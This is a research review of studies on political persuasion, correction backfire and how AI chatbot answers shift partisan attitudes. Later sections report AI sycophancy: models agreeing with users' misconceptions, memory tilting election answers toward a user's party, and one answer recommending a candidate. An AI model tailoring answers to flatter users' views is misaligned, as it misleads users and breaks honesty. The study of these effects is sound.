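Beliefs about deterrence changed more clearly than attitudes did. Each study with evidence against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in it by 0.50 points, and each study with evidence for it raised liberals' belief by 0.30. Both groups responded more to evidence against their side's usual view than to evidence for it. People who read one study on each side still rated the one they agreed with as much better conducted, so it seems that people can learn something from a study they think poorly of.

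### Corrections that backfired

The death-penalty experiment gave people conflicting evidence. A simpler test is to correct a single false or misleading claim. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) had students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read mock news articles in which a politician made such a claim. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that also corrected it. All the students then rated how far they agreed with the claim, so the experiments measured beliefs rather than attitudes.

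| Claim | Group most inclined to believe it | Effect of the correction on that group |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (2005) | Conservatives | Backfired: 64% agreed with the correction present, 32% without it |
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (2006) | Conservatives | Worked: agreement fell |
| President Bush's tax cuts raised government revenue (2006) | Conservatives | Backfired: 67% agreed with the correction present, 36% without it |
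| President Bush banned stem cell research (2006) | Liberals | No significant effect |

A fifth experiment, on a claim in Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, found no significant effects and appears only in a footnote. The corrections that backfired among conservatives did not backfire among the other students. In the 2005 experiment, 22% of the other students who did not see the correction believed the weapons existed, compared with 13% of those who saw it.

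Nyhan and Reifler suggest that people mentally argue against an unwelcome correction and so come up with more reasons for their original view. They doubt that distrust of the media is responsible, since a distrustful reader should simply ignore the correction. In the 2006 experiments, whether the article was attributed to Fox News or the *New York Times* also made no detectable difference.

The 2005 experiment included only 33 conservatives, split between the two versions of the article, so a few different answers would have closed the gap. A few months later, the correction about Iraq had the opposite effect on conservatives. Nyhan and Reifler offer several possible reasons, including simpler wording and the Bush administration's retreat from the claim, but couldn't test them. Conservatives who called Iraq the country's most important problem still seemed to resist the correction, but there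 were only eight of them.

The 2005 statement was also hard to answer because it combined several claims, including that Iraq had large stockpiles and that Saddam Hussein had managed to "hide or destroy" them just before the invasion. The correction mentioned that he had decided to destroy his chemical weapons in the 1990s. A reader who only partly remembered this might agree with the statement more after reading the correction, without having resisted the correction.

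### Larger tests of corrections

Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarized issues on which backfire seemed likely, but found none. According to *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Groups with similar percentages could still differ greatly in how much their beliefs changed.

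In an earlier draft of the study, which covered 36 issues and 8,100 people, one correction backfired, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2016). One exception among 36 could easily be chance, but this one was again about Iraq's weapons, so that issue, or the way researchers asked about it, may have been unusual. Either way, it is a poor guide to corrections in general.

In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan argues that journalists and researchers greatly overstated his earlier finding. He and Reifler had observed backfire in two of five experiments, but people cited their paper as proof that corrections generally do harm, or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs last. He now thinks backfire is extremely rare.

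Nyhan instead suggests that corrections usually help a little, but wear off and seldom reach the people who need them. Belief that Barack Obama was born in the United States rose when he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but had returned to its earlier level by 2012. Before the 2016 election, fact-checkers examined some articles on untrustworthy websites, but only 3% of the people who read one of those articles also read the fact-check. Meanwhile, politicians and friendly media keep repeating false claims. A group that still holds a false belief years after a correction may therefore have responded to it normally, or its members may never have seen it.

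### How an unreliable question can imitate backfire

Some people give a higher belief rating after a correction than before it, but much of this is probably noise in their answers. Suppose someone's real belief in a claim is 4 out of 10, but each answer she gives is equally likely to be 2 points too low, exactly right or 2 points too high. If a researcher asks her twice with no correction in between, her rating will rise by at least 2 points a third of the time. Now suppose a correction lowers her real belief to 2. Her rating will still rise by 2 points one time in nine, when her first answer is too low and her second too high. A researcher who tested many people like her might report that the correction backfired on 11% of them, even though it lowered everyone's belief.

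*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in real answers. Participants rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10. The claims ranged from the causes of the gender pay gap to whether Marmite, the British yeast spread, is mostly meat. One group read corrections, a control group did not, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later.

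In the first experiment, with 388 people, ratings rose by at least 2 points in 12.7% of cases after a correction, compared with 24.0% of cases in the control group. Without the control group, the first figure would look like roughly one person in eight backfiring. The first experiment did not assign people at random, but the second, with 532 people, did, and it led to the same conclusion. No claim in either experiment showed significantly more backfire with a correction than without one.

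The researchers also measured how consistently the control group answered the question about each claim. The less consistent the answers were, the more often the correction appeared to backfire, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 in the two experiments. Claims that people considered important, or believed strongly beforehand, were no more likely to backfire, although the usual explanation predicts they would be. Inconsistent answers may mean that the question was bad, or that people had no settled belief about the claim.

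Noise of this kind largely cancels out in the average of a large group, but less so in a small one. In an earlier review, Swire-Thompson and two of the same colleagues found that 81% of reported backfire effects came from single-question measures, which tend to be less reliable than measures with several questions. Backfire that researchers attributed to people's political views had appeared only in subgroups, and the subgroups differed from study to study. Researchers who ask one unreliable question and then examine many small groups will sometimes find one that moved the wrong way.

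### Parallel updating in two experiments

Coppock's claim about parallel updating has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that information doesn't move one group towards a position and another away from it. The strong form is that it moves every group by exactly the same amount. He grants that the strong form is false, but he thinks the differences between groups are rarely large enough to matter politically.

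One of his own experiments shows how much depends on which form is meant. He and two colleagues had people read a newspaper article by Republican senator Rand Paul arguing for a flat income tax. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the idea from 1 to 7. They ran the experiment once with people paid to do small tasks online, and once with policy professionals such as journalists, lawyers and political staff.

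| Sample | Effect on Republicans | Effect on Democrats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 860 online workers | +1.13 | +0.54 | 0.59 |
| 518 policy professionals | +0.52 | +0.29 | 0.23 |

Coppock calls this clear evidence of parallel persuasion. All four groups did move towards the flat tax, which supports the weak form, but among the online workers, Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats. That difference is about 2.4 times its standard error (the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The article widened the gap between the parties, which had been a little over one point, by more than half a point. Ten days later, Republicans had kept 80% of their shift and Democrats 58%, so the two shifts still differed by about 0.59 points.

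The article identified its author as a Republican, which may have made it more persuasive to Republicans and less persuasive to Democrats. Coppock acknowledges this but thinks most of the article's effect came from its arguments.

Another experiment better fits the idea that different groups' attitudes move equally. In June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, Guess and Coppock surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. A random third saw invented graphs in which states with stricter gun laws had more gun deaths and injuries. Among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike, support for stricter laws was 6 or 7 points lower in this third than in the control group, although each group's estimate is imprecise. The only hint of backfire was among people who considered gun control unimportant, and it disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number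 of tests they had run.

### What the experiments leave out

In 2023, five political scientists discussed Coppock's book online, and Coppock, Mutz and colleagues published the exchange as *Conversation Among Critics*. None of the five argued that backfire is common. They mainly objected that the experiments leave out much of what divides people in politics.

Coppock sets aside *group cues*, messages about which groups support which policies, and accepts that these can push people in opposite directions. When people learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republican voters usually become more favourable to it and Democratic voters less so. One critic, Eunji Kim, thought most persuasive political messages now contain such cues. If she is right, people seldom encounter messages without group cues, like those Coppock tested.

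Another critic, John Sides, contrasted the experiments with long-running opinion polls. The parties have moved in the same direction on gay rights and marijuana but apart on many other issues. Andrew Little, a third critic, replied that this divergence need not contradict Coppock, since partisans may be seeing different information. But he wondered whether the issues in the book happen to be ones where more information wouldn't lead to agreement. He added that motivated reasoning will often shrink the effect of unwelcome evidence without reversing it, so the absence of backfire doesn't show that people reason impartially.

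Survey experiments also make people read a message once, even if they might never have chosen to read it. Outside a survey, people can ignore a message, hear it many times or hear it rebutted the same day. Sides noted that experiments in natural settings probably produce smaller effects.

Finally, a question about policy can miss a change in how people feel about each other. In an early draft of his book, Coppock imagines a progressive whose uncle argues for a wall on the Mexican border. On a 100-point scale, her support for the wall falls from 2 to 1, her support for other border security rises from 20 to 25, and her liking for her uncle falls from 90 to 8. Coppock uses the example to show that people can be angry with a speaker who has partly persuaded them. But for anyone worried about social division, the 82-point drop in her liking for her uncle matters more than the 5-point rise in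 her support for border security.

### A month of opposing views

Bail and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, tested repeated exposure and found that it can backfire. They recruited about 1,650 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, and offered a random portion $11 to follow an automated account for a month. Each day the account reposted 24 messages from politicians, commentators, media outlets and campaign groups on the other side. Before and after the month, participants answered ten questions that placed their political attitudes on a scale from liberal to conservative.

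Republicans who received the offer became more conservative than those who did not. The effect was 0.11 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how spread out answers are) averaged across all of them, and an estimated 0.59 SD among those who followed the account and read it closely. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but by too little to rule out chance.

The flaws in the 1979 experiment don't explain this result, because Bail and colleagues used a control group and measured attitudes directly. The result is probably the best evidence that exposure to the other side can push people away from it. But many of the messages came from recognizable partisans, so they carried the group cues that Coppock excludes. The experiment can't separate the effect of hearing opposing arguments for a month from that of hearing opposing politicians, and it found a clear reversal in only one of the two parties.

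### Unequal shifts in the same direction

Messages made up mainly of facts or arguments rarely push people in the opposite direction. They may still move groups in the same direction by different amounts, which is harder to assess. Looking for backfire won't reveal this, so researchers have to test the difference between the groups' effects. A common mistake is to test each group separately and compare which results are statistically significant. In the flat-tax experiment, the effect was significant among Republican professionals but not among Democratic professionals. The difference between the two effects was 0.23 points, with a standard error of about 0.32, so the effects may well have been equal.

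Detecting whether an AI answer affects two groups differently takes many more people than detecting its overall effect. Suppose an experiment includes two groups of the same size. Each group's estimate uses only half the participants, so its standard error is about 1.4 times that of the overall effect. Subtracting one group's effect from the other's combines both errors, so the standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of participants, detecting a difference half as large as the overall effect takes about 16 times as many people as detecting the overall effect.

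The choice of question can also affect which group appears to move further. Guess and Coppock showed 1,169 people videos about the minimum wage. On a 7-point scale, the videos favouring an increase raised support by 0.77 points among people who had opposed it and 0.35 among those who had supported it. But supporters in the control group already averaged 6.3, so supporters had little room to rise.

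When Guess and Coppock divided the same people by party, the videos in favour raised support by 0.52 points among Republicans and 0.41 among Democrats, which narrowed the gap slightly. When people were asked what the minimum wage should be in dollars, the videos raised Democrats' figure by $1.51 and Republicans' by $0.80, which widened the gap. Both differences between the parties could be due to chance, but a researcher who had asked only one of the questions could have concluded that the videos brought the parties together, or that they drove them apart.

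## What AI answers have done to the attitudes of different groups

The experiments on articles, videos and corrections suggest that an AI answer should usually shift different groups' attitudes in the same direction, though not always by the same amount. This is harder to test with chatbots because they write something different for each person. The experiment closest to the minimum wage example avoided this problem by having people read AI-written text instead of talking with a chatbot.

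### One history in four versions

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about two episodes of US history. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. The other was a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

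The researchers randomly assigned each person to read Wikipedia's summaries or one of three versions written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For the default version, they told the model only to write as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it political opinions from survey data so that it framed the same events in a liberal or conservative way. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Readers then reported their attitudes on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to promote social justice. The researchers scored these attitudes from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

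| Version | Average score | Effect compared with Wikipedia | Effect on liberals | Effect on moderates | Effect on conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | +0.21 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | not significant | not significant | −0.17 |

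The version with liberal framing produced parallel updating. It moved liberals, moderates and conservatives in the same direction, and the three effects are within 0.03 points of each other.

The default version is more relevant to everyday use, since nobody had asked the model to favour a side. It made attitudes more liberal by 0.14 SD overall, half the effect of the deliberately liberal version. Shu and colleagues report that it had no significant effect in any of the three groups, and a further analysis found moderate support for each group's effect being zero. But the overall effect is roughly an average of the three groups' effects, so they can't all be zero if the overall effect is real. If readers were evenly split by ideology, only about 160 people in each group read each version, which is enough to detect an effect of about 0.17 points but usually not one of 0.10. Most likely, one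 or more groups' attitudes shifted slightly and the samples were too small to show it.

The version with conservative framing had a significant effect only among conservatives. As in the flat-tax experiment, that alone doesn't establish that the groups were affected differently, and the article reports no direct test of this. With groups of about 160, a difference would have to be more than roughly 0.2 points to be distinguishable from chance. If conservatives made up a third of the readers, the overall effect of −0.11 means that the other two thirds moved about 0.08 points in the conservative direction on average, so the difference between them and conservatives would be only about 0.1 points.

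There is some evidence that liberals did respond less, as the further analysis strongly supported the idea that the conservative version had no effect on them. Shu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have written that version less well because the instructions conflicted with its leanings. That could explain a weaker effect overall, but a poorly written text should also have been less persuasive to conservatives.

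All of these effects are measured relative to Wikipedia, so they don't show how much any of the texts would have changed the attitudes of someone who had read nothing. The experiment covered only two events, both protests, although the researchers found that GPT-4o tended to use liberal framing for many similar events. Daniel Karell, the senior author, calls the effects modest but thinks they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*. That is plausible, but his team measured attitudes just after people had read the summaries.

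### Conversations with no instruction to persuade

Most people talk with a chatbot rather than read a prepared text. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied such conversations with 4,088 Americans and six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each participant rated a set of policy proposals from 0 to 10, talked with one of the models about the subject, and then rated the proposals again. The 65 proposals covered subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and the design of chatbots. The models' only instruction was to keep their names secret, and the researchers encouraged participants to treat the models as discussion partners. A random quarter of participants, the control group, talked about travel instead.

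The researchers compared the changes with those in four earlier *deliberative polls* on the same proposals. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the survey again. The comparison doesn't settle whether deliberative polls are a good standard for legitimate influence.

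Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. This association was significant for proposals on US politics and for those on chatbots, and it held within each party. It did not appear in the control group, so it probably came from discussing the subject and not from thinking about the proposals twice. The six models had similar effects.

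It is less clear how much people's attitudes changed. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on US politics and 1.30 points on chatbots, but these figures count movement in either direction and include noise in people's replies. About 44% of participants said the chatbot had changed their views, but self-reports of this kind misled researchers in the death-penalty experiment.

The chatbot conversations differed from the deliberative polls in how they affected disagreement.

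| Change in disagreement | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of ratings, US politics (SD, in points) | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans (points) | −0.31 | +0.03 |

Comparing ratings before and after the conversation suggests that the rise in spread is unlikely to be chance. But the comparison with the control group is a better test, and that difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). If the conversations had no effect on spread, a difference at least this large would arise about 7% of the time. The result is weak evidence that chatbots polarize their users, and it justifies another study with more people.

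The change in the party gap was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.71). Attitudes can spread out while the party gap stays the same if people move apart within each party. Suppose half of Democrats rate a proposal 5 and the other half rate it 7. If the first half drop to 4 and the second half rise to 8, the Democratic average stays at 6, so their movement does not change the gap with Republicans. The gap is also averaged over many proposals, so the parties could have moved apart on some and closer together on others.

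Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which the other participants in a deliberative poll are less likely to do. They didn't test this. If they are right, people's attitudes moved apart partly because they received different answers, so the result is weaker evidence of how different audiences respond to the same answer.

### Warning people that the chatbot is biased

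Groups may also respond differently because one distrusts the chatbot. Polls can measure this distrust, but people who distrust chatbots also differ from other people in many other ways. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) therefore induced distrust in randomly chosen participants.

The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing. Each person had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, one group saw no warning and another read a general note that AI can be biased. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned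 towards the party they opposed. One of these two groups also read about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans in that group read about his donations to Democrats and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump.

| Warning | Average change in agreement with the false belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
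| None | −1.20 |
| Biased against your party, lighter version | −0.93 |
| Biased against your party, heavier version | −0.86 |

The heavier warning reduced the change by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. The general note made no detectable difference. Among people who had firmly held the false belief, 34% of those who saw no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the heavier warning.

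Distrust only weakened readers' responses here, although it can also reverse them. Most people seem to have treated the chatbot as slanted but still informative, and few seem to have assumed that whatever it said was false.

The 28% may be too low. The researchers selected people who agreed with a false belief the first time they were asked, so regression to the mean would have lowered some of their second replies anyway. Every group talked with ChatGPT about the belief, so this effect can't be measured separately. If it accounts for 0.3 of the 1.20 points, ChatGPT's own effect was 0.9 points, and the 0.34 points lost to the heavier warning would be 38% of that. The 0.34 figure is more reliable because it comes from a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

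DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether the warning affected the parties differently. The reduction was larger among Democrats, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). They caution that the experiment was too small for this comparison, so the result doesn't show that the parties respond equally. They also found no significant difference between strong and weak partisans, or between people who trusted AI beforehand and people who didn't.

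People who saw the heavier warning wrote more and argued more in their conversations, as judged by another language model that compared pairs of transcripts. They were not clearly more dismissive. The researchers think this fits motivated reasoning best, although someone who simply doubts a source also has good reason to question it.

Even without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. If politicians widen that difference, the same answer could become less persuasive to one party than to the other.

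### Chatbots that campaign for a candidate

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or one that argued for Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). They placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) before and after three rounds of messages.

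Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* reports that Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost 4 points towards Harris, while Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved just over 2 points towards Trump. Chatbots that supported a person's own candidate strengthened that person's existing preference.

These are before-and-after figures, so regression to the mean could account for part of them. Comparing the two randomly assigned chatbots avoids this problem. People who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump, on average, than those who talked with the pro-Harris one. This difference was about 0.8 points larger for each standard deviation by which a person initially leaned towards Trump. This directly tests whether the effect depends on prior preference, and the result is unlikely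 to be due to chance (p = 0.038).

These results still don't show that Trump supporters are easier to persuade, because the two groups heard different arguments. Trump supporters had little room to move further towards Trump, so their result mostly reflects how persuasive the pro-Harris chatbot was. Likewise, the result for Harris supporters mostly reflects how persuasive the pro-Trump chatbot was. One chatbot may have made a better case than the other. Across the experiments, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

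Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where the two chatbots' effects differed by about 10 points. In both countries the effect was again somewhat larger among people who preferred the more right-wing candidate, but neither result was statistically significant (p = 0.41 and 0.23), and these figures are consistent with either explanation.

Which group seemed to respond depended on the question. When the researchers asked Americans whom they would vote for that day, neither chatbot changed the answers of one candidate's supporters significantly more than the other's. When they asked how likely people were to vote at all, Trump supporters gave a figure 2.2 points higher after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot than after talking with the pro-Harris one, and Harris supporters gave a figure 2.1 points higher after talking with the pro-Harris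 chatbot. The pro-Harris chatbot thus made Trump supporters like her a little more and made her own supporters more inclined to vote.

About a third of the effect on candidate preference remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai point out that these were controlled experiments and that people outside them can ignore such a chatbot or hear from the other side.

### Whether people with strong views become entrenched

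Backfire is rare with articles and corrections, but one small study concludes that it may be common when a chatbot appeals to values a person doesn't share. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 336 people to a chatbot that argued for lower US defence spending, one that argued for higher spending, or one that stayed neutral. Participants rated their attitude from 1 (substantially decrease spending) to 8 (substantially increase it) before and after the conversation.

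On average, ratings rose by 0.18 points with the chatbot that argued for more spending, fell by 0.44 with the one that argued for less, and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. Compared with the neutral chatbot, only the one that argued for more spending had a significant effect. A researcher who looked only at changes within each group would have concluded that only the argument for less spending had an effect, because the fall of 0.44 was the only significant change.

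Wise and colleagues report that over half of liberals resisted the argument for more spending and a third of conservatives resisted the argument for less. They describe both results as backfire, but the percentages of people who changed their ratings suggest a weaker effect.

| Group | Chatbot | People | Raised rating | Lowered rating | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Neutral | 68 | 13% | 13% | 74% |
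| Liberals | For more spending | 62 | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Liberals | For less spending | 46 | 11% | 35% | 54% |
| Conservatives | Neutral | 35 | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| Conservatives | For more spending | 33 | 48% | 12% | 39% |
| Conservatives | For less spending | 35 | 34% | 23% | 43% |

The researchers counted the 32 liberals who didn't change their rating as backfiring. Some of them argued angrily with the chatbot, and they may have become surer of their views, but their attitudes to spending didn't change. Only 7 of the 62 liberals (11%) moved away from the argument for more spending, slightly less than the 13% who lowered their rating after talking with the neutral chatbot. Some liberals started at the bottom of the scale and couldn't go lower, so the experiment may have missed some entrenchment.

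The argument for more spending had very similar effects on liberals and conservatives. The share of people who raised their rating was 24 percentage points higher than with the neutral chatbot among liberals, and 23 points higher among conservatives.

If either argument backfired, it was more likely the one for less spending. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 raised their rating after hearing it, compared with 9 of 35 after talking with the neutral chatbot, but a difference of three people could easily be chance. Conservatives seem to have responded less than liberals to the chatbot that argued for less spending, but the groups are too small to be confident of that either.

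The study has other limits, and Wise and colleagues acknowledge some of them by calling it exploratory. It covered one policy, and 178 of the 514 people recruited dropped out or did not complete enough of the conversation. If people who disliked their chatbot were more likely to leave, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

Another of Lin and colleagues' experiments tested people with strong views more directly, using a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Participants rated their support for the measure from 0 to 100. Chatbots that argued against people's existing views raised support by 14.8 points among strong opponents and lowered it by 5.6 points among strong supporters, compared with a control group. The opponents moved further, but there were only 99 of them, and the difference between the two effects is about twice its standard error, which makes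 it borderline statistically significant. The two groups also heard opposite arguments, as in the presidential experiment.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, and found no evidence that the chatbot could increase it. Researchers told GPT-4 either to strengthen or to weaken the views that 1,968 people had stated on issues such as housing and immigration. A control group had a conversation that wasn't about politics. In the presidential experiment, by contrast, agreeable chatbots did strengthen preferences. People in that experiment said which candidate they preferred, while people in this one said how confident they were in their views, and a person can come to favour a candidate more without becoming more confident in that preference.

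### Changing the chatbot's party

A chatbot can also claim to speak for a party, which sends the group cues that Coppock sets aside. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue and stated a position on it. Each then discussed it with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers assigned the chatbot's party and stance separately, which is hard to do with human partners because a person's party often predicts their views.

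The study measured how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the other, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average difference beforehand was 47.5 points. The effects below are relative to people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Effect on the difference in warmth | Effect on how far apart the parties seem on the issue |
|---|---|---|
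| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −4.6 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −9.6 |

A chatbot from the other party that agreed with people reduced the difference in their warmth towards the two parties, mainly by making them feel warmer towards the other party. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them also reduced it, but mainly by making them feel cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement. A chatbot from the other party that disagreed reduced the difference by 3.0 points, but that effect disappeared when the researchers included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.

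Kim and colleagues used an agreeable chatbot from the person's own party as the baseline because people mostly discuss politics with allies. But that chatbot may have made people fonder of their own side. Without a group that had no political conversation, it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the other chatbots reducing hostility.

An opponent who agreed had a significant effect among both Democrats and Republicans, while an ally who disagreed had one only among Democrats. The researchers call this a pronounced asymmetry between the parties, but it has the same weakness as the result for the conservative history text, since an effect that is significant in only one group may still be similar in size in both.

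People's own positions on the issue did not become detectably more moderate or more extreme. Almost all the other effects had disappeared after a month. The exception was that people whose party's chatbot had disagreed with them still thought their party was further from their own position.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had a language model argue against people's views on immigration or on what schools should teach. According to Petrova (2026) in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, the nearly 3,700 participants moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the opposing argument but mostly did not come to respect their opponents more. An AI answer can therefore change what people think about a policy without changing how they feel about the other side, and the reverse can also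 happen.

### The experiments compared

The history experiment is the best evidence of how one answer affects different audiences, because in most of the others the wording also varied from person to person. None of the experiments was large enough to detect small differences between groups.

| Experiment | Design | What it measured | Difference between groups | Did any group move backwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
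| Shu and colleagues | 1,912 people read Wikipedia or GPT-4o | Attitudes to strikes and curricula | Conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives; the article reports no test of the difference | No significant reversal |
| Hewitt and colleagues | 4,088 people talked with one of six models about policy or travel | Attitudes to 65 proposals | Party gap unchanged; spread rose, but not significantly more than in the control group | Not reported for each party |
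| DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT, some after a warning of bias | Beliefs about economics | No significant party difference in the warning's effect | No; beliefs moved towards the economists' view even after the heavier warning |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | 2,306 people talked with a chatbot for Harris or Trump | Candidate preference | Larger effect among Trump supporters, possibly because the arguments differed | No |
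| Lin and colleagues, Massachusetts | Chatbots argued against people's strong views on a ballot measure | Support for the measure | Opponents moved 14.8 points, supporters 5.6 | No |
| Wise and colleagues | 336 people talked with a neutral or persuasive chatbot | Attitude to defence spending | Conservatives may have responded less to the argument for lower spending | Possibly conservatives, but the difference is within chance |
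| Kim and colleagues | 1,983 people talked with a chatbot of either party that agreed or disagreed | Feelings about the parties, and position on one issue | An ally who disagreed had significant effects only on Democrats | No sign that positions hardened |

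## Answers that change with the reader

Readers in the history experiment were given fixed texts, but in ordinary use, two people who ask a chatbot whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment will usually get somewhat different answers. If their attitudes then change by different amounts, they may respond differently to information, or they may have read different answers.

### Why two people get different answers

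Some of the variation is chance, since chatbots don't give the same answer every time, even to the same person (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The wording and language of the question also matter. Asking how many jobs a wage rise will destroy invites a different reply from asking whether it will help the low-paid. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English.

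Chatbots also use information about the user. ChatGPT combines information from many past conversations in the background, without being told to remember anything, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. Even with memory off, the model often has access to the user's full name and rough location, the Algorithms+Elections Project notes. Some of this is useful, because whether someone can vote in a primary depends on their state. It becomes a problem when the chatbot's answer depends on the user's beliefs and the right answer doesn't, which *PersistBench* (2026) calls memory-induced sycophancy.

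Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, comes partly from training. Developers train models to produce the kinds of answers that people rank highly, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The effect of memory is less clear. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models with memory systems agreed with users' misconceptions more than models that reread the earlier chat did. But in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), eight of nine models agreed with users' wrong beliefs about equally often with and without personalization. These results may be compatible, since users in the second study stated the wrong belief in both conditions, which may have left little room for personalization to increase agreement.

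A researcher could separate the reader's contribution from the text's by collecting the answers a chatbot writes for supporters and for opponents of a wage rise, and then randomly assigning people from both groups to read one or the other. The results might look like this:

| | Answer written for a supporter | Answer written for an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on supporters | +6 | +3 |
| Effect on opponents | +5 | +2 |

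In ordinary use, each group reads its own version of the answer, and supporters move 6 points while opponents move 2. When both groups read the same version, supporters move only 1 point more than opponents, whichever version it is. The other 3 points of the difference come from the text, which makes supporters look much more persuadable than opponents in ordinary use.

### ChatGPT before the midterms

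The Algorithms+Elections Project measured how much ChatGPT's memory changes its answers in people's own accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent election questions through their accounts. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

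The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repetition matters because two answers would differ a little even if memory had no effect. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each model received all four answers together, in random order and without labels showing which ones had used memory. A model that generally rates answers as too liberal would do so for all four, so this bias should largely cancel out.

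The difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 SD (roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) larger than the difference between two answers without memory. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 SD towards the user's own party. If this shift was the same size for both parties, memory put the answers that Democrats and Republicans received about 0.2 SD apart. These figures are in SDs of the slant ratings and don't measure changes in anyone's opinions.

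The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote, both with memory on. The partisan difference seems to come from what the answers emphasized, since their sources and tone were similar. The Algorithms+Elections Project also reports that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

When memory moves an answer towards the user's party, the answer can become more slanted or more balanced. A score of 0 is balanced, and negative scores lean Democratic. For a Michigan Democrat whose main concern was protecting democracy, ChatGPT's answer scored 0 without memory. With memory, it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. For an Ohio Republican whose main concern was drug prices, the answer scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it.

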